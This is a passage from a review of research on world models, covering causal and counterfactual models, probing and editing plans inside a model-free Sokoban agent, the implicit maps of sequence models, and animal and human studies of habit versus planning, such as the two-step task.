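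Tsividis and colleagues' experiments with weakened versions of EMPA are more informative. When they replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration, it failed about as often as Double DQN, although it could still learn rules and plan. Removing any of the planning aids also led to failures. Much of EMPA's advantage therefore comes from using its model to decide what to try next, and an agent that only learned a model from recordings would lack this advantage. They suggest giving EMPA new goals in a familiar game, such as losing as fast as possible, but did not test this form of task generalisation.

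### Causal modules in neural world models

Agents that learn from images have to find their own variables. In 2021, Nan Rosemary Ke and colleagues published a benchmark that tests whether models used for reinforcement learning discover causal structure in visual environments. Ding, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models*, used the benchmark's framework to test eight neural world models with and without a causal module. The module converts the model's internal state into a set of factors, learns a loop-free graph of directed links between them, and converts the result back.

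To test a model, they changed one variable in the simulator, such as a planet's velocity, and ran the simulator one step further. They then checked whether the model's prediction was closer to the resulting state than to other candidates. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Environment | Correct after an intervention, without module | With module | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
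| Three bodies under gravity | 12.4% | 23.7% | 7 of 8 |
| Colour changes | 25.0% | 28.3% | 5 of 8 |
| Flat shapes | 45.3% | 48.2% | 4 of 8 |
| Cubes | 25.8% | 26.9% | 5 of 8 |

Models that predicted ordinary cases accurately could still be inaccurate after an intervention. In the gravity environment, the models without the module predicted the next state correctly in 70–98% of ordinary cases but only 8.5–22.5% of cases after an intervention. The module raised two models' accuracy after an intervention from about 11% to 41%. In the colour environment, however, it lowered the best model's accuracy after an intervention from 52.6% to 35.9%, and another model's accuracy in ordinary cases from 99.5% to 16.0%.

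Ding and colleagues also tested their method in the gravity environment with parts removed. One model scored 11.5% without the method and 31.0% with all of it. Removing only the causal module lowered the score to 27.7%, so about five sixths of the gain came from other changes, such as the training procedure. On a second measure, which gives partial credit when the right answer is ranked second or third, the full method scored slightly below the original model (52.2 against 53.0). What appears to be the same combination of model and module scored only 15.0% in the main comparison, so the results also vary between tests.

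Hand-supplied variables also contributed. During training, the method can match its internal factors to the simulator's true state. Without this step, accuracy in ordinary cases fell from 91% to 9%, although accuracy after interventions fell only to 26.7%. Causal direction is unlikely to explain the gains in this environment, because the bodies affect each other's motion and a graph without loops can't fully represent that. Ding and colleagues claim only that the learned graph reproduces the general pattern of influences.

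Sparse causal models have no advantage when everything affects everything else. Ke and colleagues' benchmark includes a small grid in which heavy objects push lighter ones, and its intended causal graph has links only from heavier objects to lighter ones. Wang and colleagues point out that a light object against a wall can block a heavy one, so the true graph has links in both directions between every pair. CDL recovered this graph perfectly, but the resulting model was dense and had no advantage over the other models.

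Trying to discover the causal graph can also make an agent worse at its task. In *Transferable Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Causal Graph Modeling*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared four agents on eight simulated control tasks. The agent that used explicit causal discovery performed worst overall, behind DreamerV3 and the model-free agent SAC. They suggest that its causal discovery was unstable and that errors in its model accumulated.

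CausalDreamer, the researchers' own agent, did best overall, slightly ahead of DreamerV3. It divides the robot's measurements into groups and uses a neural network to pass information between them, but it doesn't test whether one group causes changes in another. Replacing this exchange with an ordinary network lowered performance on most tasks. Splitting the measurements into arbitrary equal chunks worked about as well as using meaningful groups such as positions and velocities. Grouping by joint worked less well. The agent therefore seems to benefit from processing its measurements in groups, whether or not those groups correspond to causal variables.

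Zhao and colleagues also reused CausalDreamer's world model on new tasks with the same simulated body, such as learning to run after learning to walk. With the reused model, CausalDreamer usually learned faster than an agent starting from scratch. They did not transfer DreamerV3's world model in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether the causal design affected transfer.

### Re-running the past with a different action

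The models so far predict what an action will do when the agent doesn't know which chance events will occur. A *counterfactual* model starts from an event that has already happened and predicts how it would have turned out if the agent had acted differently but the chance events had been the same. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) shows in a simple game that this can be easier than predicting from scratch.

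The agent sees a target between −10 and 10 and picks a number in the same range. The environment adds random noise to the pick and gives a higher reward the closer the result is to the target. Suppose the target is 3, the agent picks 1 and the result is 0. The noise must have been −1, so picking 3 would have given 2. A counterfactual model only has to learn this arithmetic, while an ordinary world model has to learn the distribution of the noise. As the researchers increased the noise, the counterfactual model became easier to learn than the ordinary one.

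The same was true when many agents shared one reward that depended on every agent's errors. An ordinary model has to predict what all the other agents will do, whereas a counterfactual model can take the observed total error, subtract its own agent's error and add the error that agent would have made with a different choice.

Kim and colleagues prove that either of two conditions is sufficient for the counterfactual model to be easier to learn. Each training example is a pair of outcomes with different actions but the same noise, and the proofs compare N such pairs with 2N ordinary observations. A simulator can produce these pairs, but they are generally unavailable in the real world. The first condition is that the noise can take many values. With 1,000 candidate counterfactual models, 269 possible values and 269 training examples are enough at the first step. The second condition is that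 chance affects the outcome much more than the action does, by a factor of about 39 in the same example.

To avoid needing pairs, they also converted an ordinary world model into a counterfactual one, using a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over cacti and ducks under birds. Their world model generates each new frame from random noise. To re-run an event, they work backwards from the observed frame to the noise that would have produced it, then generate a new frame with the same noise and a different action. The obstacles mostly stay where they were, so the agent can tell whether it survived because it jumped or because there was no cactus.

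Over 15 training runs, agents that learned with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for agents that used the ordinary model to imagine new futures. Results with the ordinary model varied so much (a spread of 14 percentage points) that a few bad runs could explain much of the difference. Both groups used the same underlying world model, so the advantage came from how they used it. The agents played the same game in training and testing, so the experiment measures learning, not generalisation to new tasks.

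Working backwards to the noise doesn't always recover the true counterfactual. For example, two machines might each have a left and a right button, with a hidden coin toss deciding which buttons win. In the first machine, both buttons win on heads. In the second, left wins on heads and right wins on tails. Each button wins half the time in both machines, so records of presses and wins can't distinguish them. But after a loss on the left, pressing right would also have lost in the first machine and would have won in the second. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that no amount of ordinary data can identify the true counterfactual in such cases without further assumptions. Kim and colleagues' learning method doesn't need the true counterfactual, because any causal model with the right transition probabilities gives correct policy updates on average.

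When the individual answer matters, one useful assumption is that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces. The counterfactual outcome is then approximately

observed outcome + predicted outcome of the other action − predicted outcome of the action taken

Suppose a world model predicts that a boat will move 10 metres with its engine on and 0 metres with it off. The boat turns its engine on but moves only 7 metres because of a hidden current. The method adds this error (7 − 10 = −3 metres) to the engine-off prediction, and so estimates that the boat would have moved 3 metres backwards with its engine off. It needs neither new training nor a causal graph. In four simulated environments, it raised the share of variation in the true counterfactual outcomes explained by the model from 38–46% to 86–96%.

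The result depends mostly on the assumption about separate forces. If the boat fell short because a worn engine delivered only 70% of its power, it would have stayed still with the engine off, but the formula would still give −3 metres. Collisions can also make the formula fail. Hand-supplied variables make the method more accurate. Its best results used labels to convert the model's internal features into physical quantities such as positions and angles. Without those labels, the method explained 73–94% of the variation.

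The researchers also used the method to find, after each event, an action that would have reached the goal. It succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but didn't know the outcome of the event. That planner faced a harder problem, because the current can be inferred from the outcome. The current may be different on the boat's next trip, and until the agent sees the result it can plan only with the ordinary model's average prediction.

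## What is found inside agents trained without a model

Kim and colleagues built a world model into their agents. A model-free agent has no such component, but its neural network might still learn to predict the effects of its actions if that helps it earn reward. Richens and colleagues' experiment on recovering a model from an agent's choices didn't test this, because its agents were model-based. Other researchers have studied the behaviour, internal activity and weights of trained networks to find out what model-free training produces.

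### Signs of planning in behaviour

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a model-free agent on Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The agent's network, called DRC, has a memory laid out like the board, with a set of numbers for each square. Before each move, the network updates this memory several times, using the numbers for neighbouring squares. The researchers gave the agent no simulator or search procedure.

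Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects, saying that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from little data and do better with more time to think. After a billion steps of training, their agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent with an explicit model. It had trained on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven. When the researchers made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start, its performance on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%.

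These results suggest planning but don't prove it, because a network that relied on rules of thumb might also need a few steps for its memory to settle.

### Reading the plan

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes as it runs. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose two activations are 0.5 and 1, and the probe for "this box will go right" has weights 2 and −1. The score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 1 = 0, which is no evidence that the box will go right.

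A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. If a network receives the time as input, a probe may be able to read the time from the network's last layer even if none of its actions depend on the time. A large probe might also compute the feature itself from a copy of the input, so researchers use small probes and compare them with probes trained on the raw input.

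Researchers can then change the feature and see whether the agent's behaviour changes too. Adding the probe's weights to the activations in the example gives 2.5 and 0, which raises the score to 5. This always changes the probe's score, but it changes what the agent does only if the rest of the network responds to those activations.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used both methods on a DRC agent. For each square of the board, they probed for two features. The first was whether the agent would step onto the square again and, if so, from which direction it would next do so. The second was whether the agent would push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction it would next do so. The board doesn't show either feature, because both depend on what the agent will do later. Probes given only a square's 32 activations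 in one layer predicted these features far better than probes given the raw board.

The researchers drew these forecasts as arrows, which formed routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one, or changed which box would go to which target. The forecasts of the agent's later moves became more accurate while it had to wait for five steps, which helps explain why extra time improves its play.

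Bush and colleagues also examined the agent after every million steps of early training. It began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans well. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) reports that the benefit appeared within 70 million steps in a similar agent. The benefit then grew on hard levels and shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the agent no longer needed the extra time on medium levels.

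### Changing the plan

To test whether the agent follows these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the squares on the short route and its weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a change as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random weights of similar size.

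| Success rate | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random changes worked surprisingly often, so some of the successes may come from disturbing the network around the short route. But changes made with the probe's weights worked much better, and in the researchers' examples the agent's internal plan also switched to the long route. This is strong evidence that the plan guides the agent's moves.

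Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it plans. Without access to the web or to Bush and colleagues' paper, the team recovered an average of 75.8% of the paper's findings. It did less well at changing the network's plan and did not discover that the network searches from both ends. The agents' language models may have seen the paper in training, although other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19.2% of the findings.

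### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to the weights of a DRC network. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square, and 59 of them store planned moves. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the 59 lowered it by 41.3%.

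The weights connecting these channels contain part of a transition model. If a "right" channel is active at one square, these weights activate it at the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Other weights extend routes backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it. When two routes compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

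The same weights apply at every square, so the rule also works on bigger boards. The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level when the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4.

This is better evidence of a model than a probe can give, because it shows how the network calculates the effects of moves. But the model is partial and mixed up with the task. Training gave the agent a small penalty for each step, yet the numbers in the plan don't reflect a route's length. The agent prefers short routes because they join a box to a target sooner. A planner's designer could change the step penalty by editing the reward table, but this network seems to have no single number to edit.

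Taufeeque and colleagues also found that earlier probes gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan. When the researchers tried to make the agent choose a different move, changing the channels for its own movement worked in 53.2% of cases, while using a probe for the same feature worked in 20.7%. For box movements, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. A probe can make the same mistake as the model fitted to the lamp and the lever, because it learns whatever predicts the feature.

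All these Sokoban tests keep the goal of pushing boxes onto targets, so they provide evidence about procedural generalisation but not about generalisation to new goals. The network's layout also suits a game on a grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a small Pac-Man game, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

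### How model-free training can produce a model-based learner

The Sokoban agent's partial model describes rules that never change. Training on many environments with different rules can instead produce an agent that works out the rules of each new one. Suppose that, in the building with the hall and two rooms, somebody changes which chest each room leads to before every round. Chest A, worth 10, is behind room L in half the rounds and behind room R in the rest. Chest B, worth 4, is always behind the other room. The agent glimpses the chest behind room L, then chooses Left or Right in the hall.

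Left and Right are both worth 7 on average, so an agent without memory earns an average of 7. A *recurrent* network, whose activations carry over from one step to the next, can earn 10 by remembering the glimpse and inferring where chest A is. Model-free training strengthens whatever behaviour earned more reward, which here means finding weights that make the network infer the wiring.

Learning happens in two loops. An *outer loop* slowly adjusts the weights over many rounds. An *inner loop* takes place in the activations during a single round, and it still works if the weights are frozen. The outer loop can be entirely model-free even when the inner loop learns a model. The 2023 review *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* describes a 2016 experiment in which purely model-free training produced model-based behaviour in this way.

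#### Agents that learn to experiment

In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether the inner loop could learn causal structure. Each round had a new causal graph with five variables, one of them hidden. In each of the first four steps, the agent chose a variable and saw the values of the others when that variable was 5. In the last step, the environment set one variable to −5, and the agent picked a variable and received its value as a reward. To do well, the agent had to predict the effects of an intervention. The researchers froze the weights and tested the agent on 408 graphs with structures it had never seen.

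One version of the agent could only observe, so it saw cases in which its chosen variable happened to be 5. The researchers compared it with a program that knew every correlation exactly but ignored the difference between observing and intervening. Suppose Y equals X plus noise, and X and the noise vary equally. When Y happens to be −5, X averages −2.5, but when somebody sets Y to −5, X still averages 0. The program predicts −2.5 in both cases. The trained agent earned significantly more than the program only when the environment set a variable that had causes of its own, which is when the correct predictions for observing and intervening differ.

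The agent could infer the direction of influence from observations because every link had a strength of 1 or −1 and all the noise was the same size, which the agent could learn during training. In the example, Y averages 5 when X happens to be 5, but X averages only 2.5 when Y happens to be 5. With arbitrary strengths and noise, the same correlations could fit either direction.

Another version of the agent, which could set variables itself, earned only slightly more overall but significantly more in graphs where the hidden variable confounded the result. Agents that chose their own experiments also did better than those that experimented at random. These tests rule out reasoning from correlations alone, but they measure only behaviour, so they don't show how the network represents a graph.

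#### Learning to experiment from records

An agent can learn this kind of strategy without running experiments during training. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues trained an agent to imitate recordings of an expert. In each recording, the expert set each of five variables in turn to see what it affected, then chose the intervention that would raise a goal variable most.

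In the recordings, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the tests it was E's strongest influence. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned nearly the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's more closely than those of four simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had led to the highest value of the goal variable. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the agent learned to experiment on just those five, even in combinations it had never seen.

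This is consistent with the proof that passive records can leave causal structure undetermined. The agent learned from the recordings how to find out what causes what, but it still had to intervene during the test. The recordings also contained the results of well-chosen experiments, unlike the shop manager's books.

### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

Networks can also perform well without learning a coherent model. The clearest evidence comes from sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence and receive no reward for acting. Like model-free agents, they are not given a model of the environment.

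In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan. The directions followed the shortest routes for some networks, the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths for others, and random walks for the rest. Almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and a probe could usually read the current location from their activations.

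However, legal turns are weak evidence of a map. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

They therefore devised two stricter tests. The first takes two routes that reach the same place and have the same final destination, and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The second takes routes to two different situations and checks whether the network identifies the continuations that are legal in only one of them. A network with a perfect map scores 1 on both tests.

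| Training routes | Location read by probe | Same place | Different situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk network's directions, it included streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. Random errors can't explain this, because directions from the true map with errors added at the same rate produced a much more accurate drawing.

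The flaws mattered when there were detours. With a 1% chance of a random detour at each turn, the shortest-route network's success rate fell from 99% to 69%. The random-walk network, which had trained on many more routes and more varied ones, still reached 74% of its destinations when the chance was 75%, so even a flawed map can be useful. The probe scores did little to predict this difference in robustness.

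### Different laws for different tasks

A year later, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested what networks reuse when they learn something new. The researchers trained a network to predict the orbits of planets, which it did almost perfectly, and then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, this should have been easy, because the force depends only on the masses of the planet and the sun and the distance between them.

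The model's predictions were poor, and a program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different one for each sample of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that was given the true masses and positions.

Networks trained on the board game Othello also failed to reuse the board position for a new task. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board from the moves so far, it often got the board wrong but the legal next moves right. It had learned roughly as much about the board as its original task required. MuZero's model can be incomplete for the same reason.

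This kind of test shows which knowledge a network readily applies to a new task, but not that other knowledge is absent, since the network might encode the forces in a form that further training doesn't use.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Kepler to Newton* that the planetary result depends on how the network receives its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided positions into 7,000 separate bins per coordinate, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. When their network was given 100 past positions, probes could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly, but the force less well. When it was given only two, the reverse was true.

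The second result is less surprising than it sounds, because any network that predicts accurately from two positions must calculate something close to the force. The two positions show where the planet would go in a straight line, and the difference between that point and its true next position is roughly proportional to the force. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions, so accurate prediction alone didn't favour learning the mechanism.

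### Readable features that the network may not use

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on chess games and tested them against a program that played legal moves chosen to make an illegal reply more likely. It got every network to play illegal moves. Against one trained on 10 million random games, it forced an illegal move in 97% of games, compared with 67% for an opponent that moved at random.

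They also used this method to test a probe that read the position of the pieces. If the network used the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, positions that made the probe less accurate should also lead to more illegal moves. An opponent that sought out such positions forced an illegal move in 54% of games against the same network, fewer than the random opponent did. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board read by the probe plays no causal role in most of their networks' predictions.

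The evidence for the Sokoban agent's plan is more direct, because changing the plan changed the agent's moves. Training may partly explain the difference. A chess network trained to predict typical games is penalised only slightly if its internal board is wrong in positions that rarely occur. The Sokoban agent earned most of its reward by getting boxes onto targets, so a plan that sent a box into a corner could make it fail the level.

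## Experiments with people and animals

Editing a plan inside a rat's brain is much harder than editing one inside a Sokoban agent, so psychologists have mostly inferred what animals and people know from how they respond when a reward or a route changes. Their results suggest that brains learn in several ways at once, but different kinds of learning can produce the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell which kinds a brain is using.

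### Rats that learned a maze without food

Around 1930, Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman let rats explore a maze of T-shaped junctions with no food in it. The rats showed little sign of learning. But when food appeared at the end of the maze several days later, they learned the way much faster than rats that had found food there from their first day. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

Tolman argued that the rats had formed a "cognitive map". A Q-learner would have learned nothing from the days without reward, since all its values would still be zero. In Russek and colleagues' simulations, however, an agent without a full transition model could also head straight for a newly placed reward by using a successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each state in future.

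Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, argue that two later experiments fit this explanation. In one, some rats explored a maze until they reached the place where food would later appear. Others explored for as long but left the maze from arbitrary places. Both groups then learned faster than rats that had not explored, but the first group learned fastest. In the other, rats had to swim to a hidden platform. Those that had previously found it in a different place were slower at first than rats new to the pool, but soon became faster.

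A successor representation depends on the routes an animal has taken, so it should be more useful if those routes ended where the reward will later be. Menezes and colleagues confirmed this in simulated mazes, using 50 trials without a reward and then 50 rewarded trials. Agents whose early trials had ended at the future reward site learned faster than those that had explored at random, practised reaching the wrong place or not explored at all.

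However, the simulated agents whose trials ended at a goal received extra replay of staying there, to represent the time that real rats spent confined in the goal box. This extra replay may account for some of their advantage. The rat experiments don't rule out a transition model either. A complete transition model would be the same whatever route the rat had taken, but a rat that explored only part of the maze would have an incomplete one.

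### Food that the animal no longer wants

*Outcome devaluation* tests whether an animal acts because it expects a particular result. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the standard design. A rat learns to press two levers, each delivering a different flavour of pellet. The experimenters then feed the rat one of the flavours away from the levers and make it ill afterwards. Finally, they let it press the levers again but withhold the food, so that the rat can't learn from the bad pellets themselves that one lever is no longer worth pressing.

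After moderate training, rats avoid the lever that used to deliver the unwanted food. After long training under suitable conditions, they may press both levers equally, which psychologists call a *habit*. The test resembles the change in which chest A lost most of its value. A Q-learner without replay would fail it after any amount of training, while a planner would always pass. Neither would change with practice as the rats do, so many researchers concluded that brains have both kinds of learning.

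Studies of brain damage support this. Russek and colleagues describe how rodents stop adjusting to devaluation after damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain. Rodents with damage to the outer part keep adjusting even after long training. But the flexible system does not have to be a planner, because a successor representation also passes the devaluation test.

### The two-step task

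A devaluation experiment gives only one chance to see how an animal responds to the change. Daw, Gershman and colleagues designed a task that tests for both kinds of learning over hundreds of trials (*Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, 2011).

On each trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. A leads to a blue screen 70% of the time and a pink screen 30% of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more symbols, each with its own chance of paying money. These chances drift slowly between 25% and 75%, so the person has to keep learning.

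Suppose every option has an estimated value of 0.5. The person chooses A, lands on the pink screen, which is the rare result, and wins a reward of 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, a model-free learner raises its value for A to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Its value for B is still 0.5, so it tends to choose A again.

A model-based learner raises its value for the winning symbol on the pink screen to 0.6 instead. It then works out the first choice from the transition probabilities:

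A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It tends to switch to B, which is more likely to lead back to the pink screen. The two learners also differ after a rare transition without a reward:

| Last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Common transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
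| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

This model-free learner updates the value of the first choice directly from the final reward. Ordinary Q-learning would update A's value from the value of the pink screen, so a win there would change A's value only on a later visit. Daw and colleagues' full model-free learner blends the two updates.

Seventeen people completed 201 trials each, and their choices showed both patterns. They repeated rewarded choices more often, as a model-free learner would, but the effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition was common or rare, as it would for a model-based learner. The model-free effect was clear in 14 people, the model-based effect in 10, and both in 7. When each person's choices were modelled using a weighted average of the two learners' values, the median weight was 61% for model-free values and 39% for model-based ones.

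Brain scans suggest that model-based and model-free learning are not entirely separate systems. Daw and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum, which researchers associate with dopamine and model-free learning, reflected a mixture of model-based and model-free predictions, although they had expected only model-free ones. The model-based share was larger in people whose choices were more model-based.

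### Can a habit look like planning?

The two-step task relies on the assumption that a model-free learner distinguishes only the situations that the experimenter has in mind. Akam and colleagues simulated learners that distinguish more situations, using a simplified task in which the common transition has a probability of 80% and each screen has only one symbol. One screen gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swap from time to time.

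One of their learners treats the end of the last trial as part of its current state. It keeps separate Q-values for four situations (a win or no win, on blue or on pink) and learns simple rules, such as "after a win on pink, choose B". It never looks ahead, but it still switches after a rare transition followed by a reward, as a planner would. Another learner infers which screen is currently better and has a fixed choice for each case. It behaves very much like a planner in both the simplified and the original task, and earns about as much.

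Researchers need data from more than the last trial to tell these learners apart. The learner with four situations responds only to the last trial, while a planner is also influenced by earlier ones. Fitting models to the whole sequence of choices also distinguished the other learner from a planner. Akam and colleagues thought these habits were especially likely in highly trained animals. They considered the evidence for planning strong in people who had been told how the task worked.

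Changing the task can also make such habits useless. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a version in which the common and rare transitions occasionally swap. After a win on the pink screen, the best choice is then sometimes B and sometimes A, so no fixed rule works for long, but a planner can update its transition model. However, *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action* (Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues, 2022) reports that a similar task was too complex for most of the people tested.

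### Habits or misunderstandings?

A person might also plan with the wrong model. In the example, someone who puts too much weight on the latest transition may now believe that A usually leads to the pink screen. After winning there, this person will plan but still choose A again, as a model-free learner would. Akam and colleagues simulated planners that gave the latest transition this much weight. The simulated planners showed a strong effect of reward and only a weak version of the usual planning pattern.

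Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) argue in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* that misunderstandings like this explain much of the apparent model-free learning. They recall in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* that some of their participants' choices fitted neither kind of learning, which made them suspect that participants were confused. They replaced abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects in a physical setting. Participants who heard the story made mainly model-based choices, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

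Later results suggest that misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation. Other researchers repeated the experiment with 59 people and the same improved instructions, and again found a mixture, even after excluding participants who had misunderstood the task.

Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues told 67 healthy volunteers nothing about the task's structure. At first, the volunteers chose in a model-free way, and after three sessions of 300 trials only 10 of them were using a model. Three kinds of planner with an incorrect model of the task fitted the choices worse than the standard learners did. Model-based choices increased strongly once the researchers explained the structure.

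Even in the first session, people had learned something about the transitions. They pressed the next key in about 399 milliseconds after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, so they were preparing for the screen they expected. But their choices between A and B showed no clear sign of this knowledge. People can therefore learn a partial model of their environment without using it to choose, just as the chess networks seemed to represent the board without using that representation to pick moves.

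### Changed rewards and changed transitions

The two-step task can't easily distinguish a planner from a learner with a successor representation. A 2017 experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues distinguishes them by changing either rewards or transitions, as in the building with the hall and two rooms. As Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024) describe it in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, people first saw two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. They then saw only the second and third pictures, with either the rewards or the third pictures swapped between sequences. Finally, they chose between the two opening pictures.

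People did well above chance after both changes, though not perfectly, and they adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed transitions. A mixture of a planner and a Q-learner can't easily explain this difference. The planner adjusts to both changes and the Q-learner to neither, so any mixture should adjust to both equally well.

A successor representation adjusts to changed rewards but not to changed transitions. If the planner still controlled 60% of choices and a successor representation controlled another 20%, people would adjust to changed rewards in 80% of cases and to changed transitions in 60%. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation.

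Momennejad and colleagues ran a second experiment to test whether people just find new transitions harder to learn than new rewards. Each person played four games. In one, a large new reward appeared behind an option that the person previously had no reason to choose. Only a reward had changed, but a successor representation fails here, as it did with the third chest behind the side door. People adjusted less well than after an ordinary reward change and about as well as after a change of transitions, which supports the successor representation.

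Other mechanisms are also possible. Giallanza and colleagues reproduced the first experiment's results with a neural network that stores individual experiences and retrieves those most similar to its current situation. Kool, Cushman and Gershman note in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* that cells in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, repeat sequences of activity from earlier journeys while an animal rests or sleeps. This replay could also help a brain adjust by training a habit in advance, so that the animal doesn't need to plan when it chooses.

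There is some evidence that people look ahead when they choose. In slides titled *computational mechanisms of decision making*, Daw describes a version of the two-step task that uses pictures from categories, such as faces and tools, that produce recognisable brain activity. People who showed more activity for the pictures they were about to reach also made more model-based choices.

### When does a brain plan?

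In 2005, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that the brain selects between a model-free and a model-based system by using whichever is less uncertain about an action's value. Kool and colleagues explain that the model-free system is uncertain because it has limited experience, and the model-based system because it has limited capacity for computation.

For example, suppose that the expected squared errors after n trials are

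model-free: 10/n

model-based: 2/n + 0.1

The planner learns more from each trial, but its error is always at least 0.1 because it can't evaluate every possibility. Its error equals the habit system's after 80 trials, so the brain should plan until then and rely on habit afterwards. This explains why devaluing a reward stops affecting an animal's behaviour after long training.

The same formulas show the effects of other conditions. If the environment changes so often that only the last 50 trials are relevant, n never exceeds 50 and the brain should always plan. If time pressure makes planning less accurate and raises its squared error from 0.1 to 0.4, habit should take over after only 20 trials. Making every reward five times as large should not change when habit takes over, because both squared errors grow by a factor of 25 and are still equal at 80 trials.

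Kool and colleagues propose instead that people compare the benefits of planning with its mental cost. They should plan when

stakes × (average reward with planning − average reward with habit) > cost of planning

In Akam and colleagues' simulations of the simplified task, a planner won on 64.9% of trials and a model-free learner on 59.4%. If a win is worth 1, planning gains 0.055 per trial. That gain is too small to justify planning if the effort counts as a loss of 0.1 per trial. With rewards five times as large, the gain would be 0.275 and planning would be worthwhile. In the original two-step task, the two learners won on 55.7% and 55.8% of trials, so planning isn't worth any effort there, however large the rewards.

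This theory also predicts more habit after long training in a stable environment, because the gain from planning shrinks as the learned values improve. If the environment changes, those values become wrong and the gain returns. Time pressure matters because planning delays other rewards. Someone who could earn 2 points a second by habit would lose 1 point by planning for half a second. Mehdi Keramati and colleagues had already proposed in 2011 that this lost reward be used to measure the drawback of planning.

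#### Testing the theories

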